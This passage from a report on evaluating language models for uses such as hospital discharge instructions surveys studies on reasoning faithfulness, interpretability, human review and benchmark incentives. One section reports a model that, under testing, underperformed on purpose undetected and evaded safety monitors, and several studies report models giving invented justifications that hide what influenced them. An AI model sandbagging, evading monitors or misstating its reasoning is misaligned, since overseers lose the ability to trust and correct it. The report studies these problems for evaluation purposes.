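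A low faithfulness rate shows that a model's stated reasons leave out influences that matter, but a high rate shows only that they include the influences researchers thought to plant. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that models invented justifications on ordinary prompts with no planted hint, at rates that varied widely between models. Whether a model acknowledges an influence can also depend on the kind of influence. Young describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1's reasoning acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

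All these figures concern the chain of thought, which a clinician may never see. When Young searched for keywords in the reasoning and the final answers separately, about 87.5% of the reasoning passages mentioned the hint but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For gpt-oss-120b, the model in the NHS study of medication reviews, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress mention of the hint. A more mundane explanation is that the prompt asked the model to select one option, which hardly called for an explanation. Either way, someone who read only the answer would usually not have learned about the hint.

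### Stated reasons in medicine

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Without a hint, the models answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly. When a one-sentence hint named a wrong option as correct, they chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, so in most cases the hint overrode a right answer. The explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude's did about half the time.

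A second test checked whether the stated steps had any effect. For each step of a model's reasoning, the researchers blanked out the corresponding information in the question and asked again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. Removals also seemed to help more often than they hurt, which Afolabi and colleagues take as a sign that the reasoning was often a justification made up afterwards.

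The 10% figure also has a more benign explanation, which is that the remaining reasons can be enough to support the same answer. If a patient has three signs of pneumonia, a doctor who hears about only two may still diagnose pneumonia, even though all three were good reasons. The evidence that removals helped is also weak, because it depends partly on the questions each model first got wrong, only eight to 14 per model, and the 95% interval excluded zero only for ChatGPT.

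*A rubric landscape* nevertheless calls this study the closest partial solution for clinical reasoning, but notes that it covers only multiple-choice questions. No equivalent exists for free text such as discharge instructions. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) also removes medical concepts from questions to see whether the answer changes, and warns that a model may answer correctly while citing concepts that don't determine its answer. According to its subtitle, accuracy and consistency are misleading indicators of faithfulness. The hospital therefore can't assume that a service with a good test record also gives correct explanations of its answers.

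### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Developers also use the chain of thought to monitor agents. They run software that reads an agent's reasoning while the agent works and raises an alarm if the text suggests, for instance, that the agent is about to bypass a security control. This can work even when the reasoning is an incomplete explanation, as long as it contains enough signs of trouble for the monitor to notice. This property is called monitorability.

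In September 2026 the monitorability of a leading model got worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The model's system card describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

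OpenAI adds that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This suggests better behaviour if the flags were based on the model's actions, but if they depended on what was visible in its reasoning, lower monitorability could itself have reduced the count.

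OpenAI had little to gain from publishing the finding, which makes it easier to believe. The finding doesn't show that Astra often evades monitors in ordinary use. But the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was for the previous model, and OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. The hospital would have to worry about this mainly if it gave the service tools, such as the ability to change prescriptions, because a service that only writes drafts can do little that the drafts don't show.

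### Looking inside the model

One alternative is interpretability research, which studies the numbers a model computes while producing its output. So far, mainly researchers and developers use it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of calculations estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get the right answer. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. This explanation was plausible but didn't match the calculation the researchers had traced.

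This is stronger evidence than a hint experiment can provide, because researchers can alter the internal numbers and check that the output changes as predicted, but it covers only one sum. The same researchers estimated that their method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Writing a discharge instruction takes far more steps than adding two-digit numbers, and a partial account could miss the step that went wrong.

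Interpretability could also help without fully explaining the model. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from the model's internal numbers. Young cites research that uses probes to look for signs of whether an answer is correct that are missing from the chain of thought. Suppose a probe flagged 90% of seriously wrong drafts and 1% of the others (these figures are invented). If one in 10,000 drafts from the service were seriously wrong, the hospital's pharmacists would reread about ten flagged drafts a day and catch nine out of ten of the seriously wrong ones.

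It is hard to show that the probe catches 90% of failures. At one failure every ten days, the hospital would need almost three years to collect 100 genuine failures to test it on. Planting errors in finished drafts wouldn't solve this, because the model didn't make those errors and its internal numbers may show no trace of them. Researchers could provoke more failures with unusually difficult records, but they would have to show that the probe works equally well on ordinary ones.

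A pass mark would also require data on outcomes. Doctors can call a blood pressure dangerous because they have followed many patients and know what happened to those with high readings. Researchers have no comparable record linking patterns inside a language model to how often it fails on a hospital ward. Until they have one, they can use interpretability to find particular faults and cast doubt on some explanations, but not to certify that a system is safe enough.

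### Do we need to understand a system that works?

People who think that testing is enough often point to medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, and it is still unclear how lithium steadies mood. Doctors can justify prescribing these drugs because there is evidence that patients who take them do better. If a drafting service made fewer serious errors than doctors do, refusing to use it because nobody understood its calculations would harm patients.

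This is a good argument against demanding a full account of a model's internal workings, but it does little to justify secrecy. Even when nobody fully understands how a medicine works, its maker has to know exactly what is in each tablet, and regulators examine how the maker ran the trials and what side effects appeared. The tablet also stays the same after the trial, whereas a supplier may replace a language model within months. The comparison supports using a system that nobody fully understands only if its version is fixed and outsiders can inspect its tests.

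People who have to live with a decision, on the other hand, need to know what it was based on. Imagine a benefits office that uses a model to help decide claims and refuses a woman's application. Even if the system is right 999 times in 1,000, she can't tell from that whether her case is the exception. To contest the refusal, she needs to know which facts and which rule the office relied on. She might then find that the office had used last year's income.

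She doesn't necessarily need a faithful account of the model's calculations. If the facts are correct and the rule excludes her, the refusal is justified however the model reached it, and an official can check both without knowing anything about language models. But that check isn't enough when the rule leaves room for judgment, because the model could give an acceptable reason when something improper, such as her postcode, changed the decision. The hint experiments show that stated reasons can omit this kind of influence. The office would do better to resubmit many applications with only the postcode changed and count how many decisions change.

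So the claim that sensitive uses require transparency is too broad. Every such use requires disclosure of how the tests were run, because otherwise nobody can judge the evidence that the system works. Anyone with a right to challenge a decision also needs to know its factual and legal grounds, and the law may require more. Neither argument shows that anyone must understand the model's internal computation before it is used.

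### Catching a wrong dose

Suppose a patient was taking 5 mg of warfarin a day on admission and the hospital's doctors reduced the dose to 3 mg. The service drafts an instruction to take 5 mg, and a clinician has a minute or two to check it.

The developer's account of its training data won't help her. A good test report might, if it included a warning that the service sometimes copies doses from before admission, because she would know to check the doses. But she couldn't learn from the report that the service had made this error today. If the service added a note that the dose came from the current prescription, the note would falsely reassure her. A probe might flag the draft, but she would still have to find the error.

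The clinician needs to know where the number came from. Lucas and colleagues cite research showing that explanation tools tend to describe how a model works, but users want to know whether they can trust a particular output. They recommend splitting an output into separate claims and checking each against the documents that the system retrieved. Tools of this kind call the resulting score "faithfulness", but it measures how well the documents support the answer, not whether they reflect how the model produced it. In the warfarin case, the screen could show the 5 mg instruction next to its dated source entry and the latest prescription, which is for 3 mg. She could then see the mistake without knowing anything about the model.

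Ordinary software should fetch those entries directly from the record, because a model that writes the wrong dose could also misquote the source. The display would need to list any current prescriptions missing from the draft, since an omitted drug has no line to attach a source to. Even then, the display wouldn't reveal errors in the record itself.

Lucas and colleagues checked their tool's 18 metrics against reference software. This shows that the tool calculates the scores correctly, but not that it helps clinicians catch more errors. The hospital could test this by planting wrong doses in drafts and showing the sources to only half of the checkers. If the checkers caught 70% of the errors without sources and 90% with them, about 60 planted errors in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. This experiment would be much smaller than the 30,000-draft test needed to establish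 the failure rate, and it would measure transparency by what it enables a reader to do.

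## Do models that pass tests work when people use them?

Showing a clinician the latest prescription beside the draft helps only if she looks at it and acts on it. Researchers have to study people at work to find out whether they do this. The most useful studies compare the results of the model alone, people using the model, and people working without it, but few studies measure all three.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

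Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, made the full comparison with 1,298 adults in Britain. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three models from 2024 or to a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would at home. Each group gave 600 responses.

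| Who named at least one relevant condition? | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, at some point in its conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant, in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

People without a chatbot named a relevant condition in a little under half of cases, and their odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of chatbot users. The chatbots made no significant difference to the choice of action. The models alone chose the right action in 56.3% of cases on average, but people using them did so in no more than 44.2%, about the same as people without one.

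Much of the models' knowledge never helped participants, partly because participants left out relevant information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message gave only part of it. People with no medical training also had little basis for choosing between the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct, and participants' final lists were hardly more accurate (38.7%). Small differences in wording could also change the advice greatly. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

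The participants were acting out scenarios, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully. Part of the gap may also come from the scoring, since a model that lists many conditions has more chances to include a relevant one. Newer models may ask better questions, but a supplier couldn't show this with exam results, because when the researchers gave the models exam questions on the same topics, the scores were largely uncorrelated with how the conversations went.

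Tests with simulated patients were not much better at predicting how chatbots would perform with real people. When the researchers replaced each participant with a language model playing the same part, the chatbots scored higher. The simulated patients also varied less than real people, and the results only weakly predicted which conversations would go badly. In announcing the study, the University of Oxford (2026) compared the testing such systems need with clinical trials for new medicines.

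### Clinicians with a second opinion

Clinicians know which facts matter and can recognise bad advice, so they should get more from a model. The largest body of evidence comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o during the visit. It shows green if the model finds nothing wrong, yellow for advice the officer may open, and red for a warning the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

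*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent physicians rated a sample of the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had the tool. That is one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance.

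Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda. The physicians also judged care from the officers' notes, so a tool that prompts officers to write fuller notes could improve the ratings more than it improves the care. Korom and colleagues had language models rate the visits too, and the models' ratings showed a larger benefit than the physicians' did (22% fewer treatment errors, according to GPT-4.1), which is a reason to be wary of studies that rely on a model as the judge.

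Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. Three of the researchers worked for Penda and none for OpenAI. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

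These raw percentages slightly favour the control group, but the adjusted result leans towards the AI group, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment allows for differences between clinics and officers, which matters because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients in the AI group, but anything from 13 fewer to one more is plausible.

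The tool did improve the officers' paperwork and appeared to improve their decisions. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and the treatment plan (1.71) appropriate in the AI group. The title of the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* refers to these secondary results. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have missed a child's condition, which a specialist then began to treat. Such cases can occur even when the average effect is small, because most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does.

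The experts attributed no serious harm to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harm. By the rule behind the hospital's 30,000-draft test, seeing no serious harm in 4,693 patients rules out only rates above about one in 1,600. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients. They also note that the tool might help more in clinics with lower standards than Penda, which already audits its clinicians closely, and that a newer model might do better than GPT-4o.

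The trial also shows that people who have the final say can disregard a model's good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officer's decision was justified in only 284 cases. Of the other 716, at most 195 involved full compliance and at most 82 involved neutral or unsafe advice, so in at least 439 cases an officer failed, without good reason, to follow sound advice fully.

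### Legal research and city rules

The best-known study of legal research tools tested the software without lawyers using it. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford asked about 200 questions of products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which find legal documents and use a model to answer from them. Some of the marketing had promised answers free of hallucinated citations. The tools gave false answers, or cited sources that did not support what they said, between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4 without a legal database did so 43% of the time. Many of the questions were deliberately difficult, and the products have changed since, so these figures don't show how often a lawyer would get such answers today.

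Later results are better. In a 2025 comparison by the testing company Vals AI, several research tools scored between 74% and 78% overall on legal questions, while lawyers working without AI scored 69%. In a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), 127 law students did legal tasks with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview or with Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal sources. Both tools made the students faster and improved much of their work. Students submitted more invented material when using o1-preview than when working without AI, but about the same amount when using Vincent AI. Retrieval seems to have helped, though students who know that researchers will mark their work may check it more carefully than a busy lawyer would.

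Courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing nonexistent cases in their filings. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has collected hundreds of decisions about such invented material. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI in the same period, so we can't calculate an error rate from the collection. It does show that people don't always check, even when they have a professional duty to and can be penalized for failing.

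In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about rules and permits, with no professional in between. In March 2024 journalists at The Markup found that it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and told landlords they could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Both are illegal. The journalists were looking for mistakes, so their findings don't show how often ordinary users received bad advice. The city left the chatbot running and added warnings to check its answers, but such warnings are of little use to business owners who ask because they don't know the rules. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut the chatbot down.

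Britain's Government Digital Service was more cautious with a similar chatbot for its website, GOV.UK. It invited about 1,000 people to try the chatbot. In January 2024, it reported that most of them found the chatbot useful, but that the answers were not accurate enough for a government site. User satisfaction would therefore have been a poor reason to release it.

### Combining scripted tests with human testers

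Each of these studies examined one product in one setting. Through its ARIA programme, NIST is trying to include human testers in evaluation from the start. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were planning trips, planning meals and discussing television series without giving away the plot. NIST chose these harmless tasks as stand-ins for more serious ones. For instance, an application that reveals a plot twist might also reveal private information.

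Each application went through scripted prompts, red teaming (in which people try to make it break its rules) and field testing (in which people use it as they normally would). According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), the nonprofit Humane Intelligence opened the red teaming to members of the public. Trained annotators then read the conversations, and the testers filled in questionnaires. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how NIST combined the answers in a "measurement tree", which averages related answers step by step so readers can trace an overall score back to individual responses. NIST (2025) published scores for three applications on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean greater risk.

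| Application | Scripted prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Scripted tests made A and B look safer than they did with human testers, but made C look much worse. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that C may have struggled with automated prompts, that the prompts may have been unrealistic, or that users may have missed problems that annotators noticed. Missed problems are probably not the main explanation, because annotators read the conversations in both tests and rated C's basic functioning at 9.00 in the scripted test and 1.88 in the field test.

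The pilot was too small to show which kind of test best predicts trouble in real use. The television script had three prompts and the meal-planning script had eight. Only 19 of the 70 human testers took part in field testing. NIST did not calculate the scores' uncertainty and warns against using them to rank models. In 111 of 741 decisions, annotators could not tell whether an application had broken a rule. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that the programme does not certify products. In September 2026, NIST followed the pilot with a manual for planning such evaluations.

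### What a human reviewer can contribute

Hospitals usually deal with an unreliable model by having a clinician check its output, and some laws require human oversight. The rate of serious errors that get past the reviewer is

error rate of raw drafts × (1 − share of errors the reviewer catches).

Suppose one raw draft in 1,000 contains a serious error. A reviewer who catches 90% of these errors leaves one in 10,000 drafts, which just meets the hospital's limit. A reviewer who catches 60% leaves one in 2,500. At 1,000 drafts a day, the first reviewer would miss about 37 seriously wrong instructions a year and the second would miss 146. Review can therefore make up for a model that fails ten times too often, but only if reviewers catch as large a share of the errors as the hospital assumes.

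Reviewers also introduce errors. If the clinician changes one good draft in 5,000 in a way that could seriously harm the patient, that adds two errors per 10,000 drafts to the one that review misses. The total is then three in 10,000, well over the limit.

Controlled studies have found catch rates well below 90%. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to answer patients' messages using drafts they believed came from an AI system. Four of the 18 drafts contained planted errors, and the doctors missed about two-thirds of them. They sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited. A catch rate of one-third would leave the hospital with one serious error in every 1,500 drafts, or about 243 a year.

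Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, they often followed it anyway, and accuracy fell to about 20% for the least experienced and about 45% for the most experienced.

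Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. In a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan who had about 20 hours of training in using AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Half received sound advice on all six cases, and the others received advice with deliberate errors in three. The doctors who received the errors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The trial had no untrained group that received the errors, so it's unclear how much the training helped.

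### Why reviewers miss rare errors

The errors in these experiments were far more common than one in 1,000, which probably made them easier to catch. People who rarely find what they are looking for are quicker to decide that it isn't there. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers searching cluttered images for a particular kind of object missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

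Even a careful reviewer has reason to dismiss a weak suspicion when errors are rare. Suppose an unusual dose is 20 times as common in seriously wrong drafts as in good ones. If half of all drafts were seriously wrong, a draft with an unusual dose would have a 95% chance of being wrong. If only one draft in 1,000 were, the chance would be 2%, and 49 out of 50 searches through the patient's record would find no serious error. After a few weeks of this, a clinician with patients waiting to go home may well stop searching.

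Language models' errors are harder to catch because they tend to be plausible. A tired doctor's mistake may come with other signs of haste, but a model writes a wrong dose as fluently as a right one. In the earlier warfarin example, 5 mg is an ordinary dose, and only the patient's record shows that the dose should be 3 mg.

Because errors are rare, a reviewer's catch rate is also hard to measure. If the hospital plants 29 errors and its reviewers catch them all, it can claim with 95% confidence that they catch at least 90% of errors like these. But planting 29 errors at the natural rate of one in 1,000 would take 29,000 drafts. If the hospital plants them more densely to save time, reviewers will be more alert than usual and the measured catch rate will be too high.

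Airports already use this effect. Their X-ray machines sometimes add a fake weapon to the image of a real bag, which keeps screeners looking and lets the airport measure how many they find. The hospital could permanently mix planted errors into its reviewers' work for the same reasons. It would need a dependable way to remove the faulty drafts before they reached patients, and the measured catch rate would apply only while the planting continued.

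### Why a second model may miss the same errors

A second model doesn't get bored, but its errors may coincide with the first one's, as with other software. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared large numbers of language models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models learn from much of the same text, and in the hospital both would also read the same record. If the warfarin prescription is missing from it, neither can detect the omission.

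The same difficulty arises when a model and then a clinician check each draft. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of errors are obvious and 20% are subtle, and that each checker catches 95% of the obvious ones and 40% of the subtle ones. Each checker then misses 16% of errors. Both miss 7.4%, nearly three times the 2.6% expected if their misses were independent, because most of what the first checker misses is subtle and the second is likely to miss it too. The second check is still worth having. With one error in 1,000 raw drafts, the rate would be about one in 6,000 after one check and one in 13,500 after both.

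A checker that works differently would add more. A conventional program that compares the draft's drugs and doses with the current prescriptions would catch the 5 mg error every time, as long as the record was right and the program read the draft correctly. A clinician who talks to the patient may discover a medicine that isn't in the record.

### When people and models do better together

People and machines working together often do worse than the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found this on average across 106 experiments, most of which did not involve language models. Working together tended to improve results when people were better at the task than the machine, and to worsen them when the machine was better. Bean, Payne and colleagues cite two medical examples in which doctors diagnosing cases with a language model and radiologists reading chest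 X-rays with an AI system did worse than the machine alone.

Combining people's answers with models' does sometimes improve accuracy. Zöller and colleagues (2025) gave five language models more than 2,000 written medical cases that doctors had already diagnosed. When the researchers combined the diagnoses by a fixed rule, mixed groups of doctors and models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models. Doctors and models tended to make different mistakes, so one could often supply a diagnosis that the other had missed. The doctors had not seen the models' answers, so automation bias could not have affected their diagnoses.

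Another way to divide the work is to let a system decide only the cases in which it is most confident. Leibig and colleagues (2022) tested this for breast screening, using past mammograms from Germany and sending the remaining cases to a radiologist. The image-reading system was less accurate than the radiologists when it had to decide every case, but together they increased the share of cancers found by 2.6 percentage points compared with a radiologist alone, and raised fewer false alarms. This works only if the system's confidence separates its good answers from its bad ones, which was rarely true of the agents Rabanser and colleagues tested on airline tasks.

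Penda's arrangement has a similar advantage, because the clinician decides first and the model then checks for mistakes. The hospital could do the same by having doctors write the instructions and the service check them. But doctors would then save no writing time, and Penda's experience suggests that they would disregard many good warnings. Penda had to work to prevent this. In early tests, missing details in patients' histories triggered so many red alerts that Penda adopted a more lenient threshold. The benefit grew once managers encouraged officers to use the tool.

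The hospital can compare such arrangements before any patient depends on them. In *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*, Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025) recommend user studies and "shadowing", in which staff assess a model's output but do not act on it. Shadowing would measure how often the raw drafts are wrong, but only a trial with and without the service would show whether patients get better instructions. If doctors working alone made one serious error per 1,000 patients and the service halved that rate, the hospital would need about 47,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

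## Why have better evaluations not been built?

Most of the methods a hospital needs to evaluate a drafting service have existed for decades. Doctors have run randomised trials since the 1940s, and in 1993 Butler and Finelli worked out how much testing rare software failures require. Yet few of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. At least six explanations are plausible, and each calls for a different remedy.

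### What earns credit and sales

Researchers in machine learning mostly win recognition by beating the best existing score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, following Hardt, calls this the field's "iron rule". *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 critiques of benchmarks for the European Commission's research centre. Some of the critics see a direct conflict between evaluating models well and publishing new ones. If a team spends three months looking for its model's failures instead of raising the model's score, it may have less to publish.

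Companies use high scores to attract customers and investors. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on an earlier version of the ARC-AGI puzzles. Developers can evidently fund testing when the results help them sell a model.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, interviewed ten people who work for model developers. One said evaluations of social impact often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". They also graded 186 reports that developers had released with their models, from 0 (no mention of a topic) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation). Scores for environmental impact averaged about 2 in mid-2022 and about 0.2 in 2025. The 2022 average covers only nine models, but it shows that developers could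 report this information, so difficulty is a poor explanation for the fall. Another interviewee said the environment had become a touchy subject. Offensive content, which can embarrass a company, received the most consistent attention.

These results concern social impact, and developers may treat reliability differently. A hospital would presumably pay more for a service that failed less often, if it could identify one. Without a trusted test, buyers can't easily tell a careful supplier's claims from a careless one's, so the careful supplier earns little from its extra work. Better information for buyers would therefore also change developers' incentives.

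### Developers as their own examiners

Most of the available information about a model comes from the company that sells it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers public information about 30 widely used agents. No information was found for 135 of the 240 entries about safety (56%), compared with 227 of all 1,350 entries (17%). Only four agents had public safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than of the underlying model. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, and four of them sent substantive comments. Some may have run tests they didn't publish, but a buyer can't use those results.

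Outsiders tend to report in more detail than developers. On the same scale from 0 to 3, Reuel and colleagues gave developers' reports an average of 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. The comparison probably overstates the difference, because the researchers found the outside evaluations by searching for each topic, whereas a developer's report scored zero on any topic it left out. Outsiders also can't measure what only the developer knows, such as how much computing power it used or how it treated the workers who labelled its data.

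Developers also control how closely outsiders can examine a model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that testers get inconsistent access, information they often can't verify, and days rather than weeks to do the work. Some recent evaluations have allowed more time and let testers read the model's reasoning. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), testers often have only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read the outputs. Developers decide whether testers can also examine the model's internal calculations, its training data or the results of the developers' own tests.

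The hospital needs only black-box access to generate 30,000 drafts and count the failures, and it already has its own records of real patients. It still needs the developer to give notice of changes to the model and full reports of earlier tests. Access to the model's internal calculations would matter more to someone investigating whether the model behaves differently when it is being tested.

Even models that anyone can download are not well tested for particular uses, so access is not the only obstacle. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian public agency that wants to run a model on its own computers to answer questions about public services. The agency can test the candidates as much as it likes, but it may have no suitable safety test. The main collection of Norwegian benchmarks has 24 datasets, none of them on safety, and multilingual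 safety benchmarks do not cover Norwegian. Building a new benchmark may cost more than the agency can afford.

### A test that many need and nobody buys

Suppose a good test of discharge instructions would cost ten times what it is worth to any one hospital. No hospital would build it alone, and each would do better to wait for another to pay, even though 50 hospitals together would gain five times what it cost.

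A public good, such as a lighthouse, is something everyone can use once it exists. Unlike a lighthouse, a shared test becomes less informative with use, because each supplier that sees the cases can tune its service to them. Whoever builds the test therefore has to keep the cases secret and run it on suppliers' behalf. Hospitals also differ in their patients and routines, so each would still have to reweight the results and do some testing of its own.

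Developers do pay for some shared tests. OpenAI created HealthBench with the help of 262 doctors and released it for free. But the company chose what to test, and HealthBench tests how models converse about health, which is a different task from writing discharge instructions.

Public bodies can also pay for evaluations, and they have less reason to want a flattering result. Quanta Magazine reports that in 1987 the American defence research agency DARPA ran a benchmark for speech recognition. The best AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods, and the result contributed to a long slump in interest and funding. A company would probably not have published such a result about its own product.

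### Comparing models without an answer key

Gautam and colleagues offer a cheaper substitute for organisations like the Norwegian agency. In their free software, SimpleAudit, one model plays a member of the public in a fixed set of scenarios, the candidate model replies, and a third model grades each conversation from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4. The software rescales the average grade to a score out of 100 and reports the share of zeros separately.

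The researchers had no correct answers to compare the grades with, so they had to check the method indirectly. They altered copies of several models so that the copies no longer refused harmful requests. With reliable models as questioner and grader, a run of the ordinary version outscored a run of the altered one at least 89% of the time. The choice of candidate had the largest effect on the score (0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the choices of questioner (0.28) and grader (0.25) also mattered. The score from a single run of an ordinary model was typically 8.3 points away from that model's ten-run average. With nine runs the gap was 0.9 points, but it was bound to be small because the nine were among the ten.

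A model that has lost its refusals is easy to catch, so the check doesn't show that SimpleAudit could distinguish between two competent services that differ in how often they omit a drug. The check also used only eight scenarios. The smallest grader gave a mild grade or a pass to 44% of the conversations that a leading model had rated as serious failures, compared with about 10% for better graders.

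Gautam and colleagues say their checks don't establish how safe a model would be in real use. When they compared two models for the Norwegian public sector, Borealis and Gemma 3, which one was safer depended on the kind of scenario and the measure of risk. The hospital could use this method to choose between two suppliers, but not to show that either meets the hospital's limit on serious failures.

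### Results that expire

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. The lead on that index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median leading model kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that no model since GPT-4 has led for much more than three months. The hospital's full test needs ten weeks of drafts, so a typical leading model would lose its place before the pharmacists had finished reading them.

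Test results don't become wrong when newer models overtake the tested one. The hospital can keep relying on them for as long as its contract keeps the tested version in place, and can weigh that against missing any improvements in newer models, which might fail less often.

Benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. By then, the best models score so highly that the test no longer separates them. This is a serious problem for anyone ranking models, but for the hospital, a service that gets almost every case right would be good news. The hospital could reuse its secret cases, definitions and trained markers on the next version, so it wouldn't have to pay for everything again.

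### No agreed definition of failure

In arg min's *Benchmarking Culture*, machine-learning researcher Ben Recht defines evaluation as measuring the gap between what people have said they expect of a system and what it does. If a profession hasn't said what it expects, testers have nothing to measure against. For instance, doctors may all want discharge instructions to be "complete" without agreeing on whether to list a medicine that the patient stopped taking last year.

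*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines why doctors disagreed about whether models' answers met written criteria. The doctor's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case, so finding stricter or more lenient doctors would do little to reduce disagreement.

Doctors disagreed more often when the case was missing information (an odds ratio of 2.55). If they would otherwise disagree about 20% of verdicts, missing information would raise that to 39%. Real medical ambiguity made no difference (1.01). This is encouraging, because test writers can fill in missing information but can't remove uncertainty from medicine. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the variation remains unexplained.

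Doctors disagreed most about answers of middling quality, though this is partly due to how the study measured quality. The hospital's pharmacists would probably agree more often about an omitted warfarin instruction than about a clumsy sentence. The hospital could therefore begin with a short list of serious failures.

### Requests that nobody can list in advance

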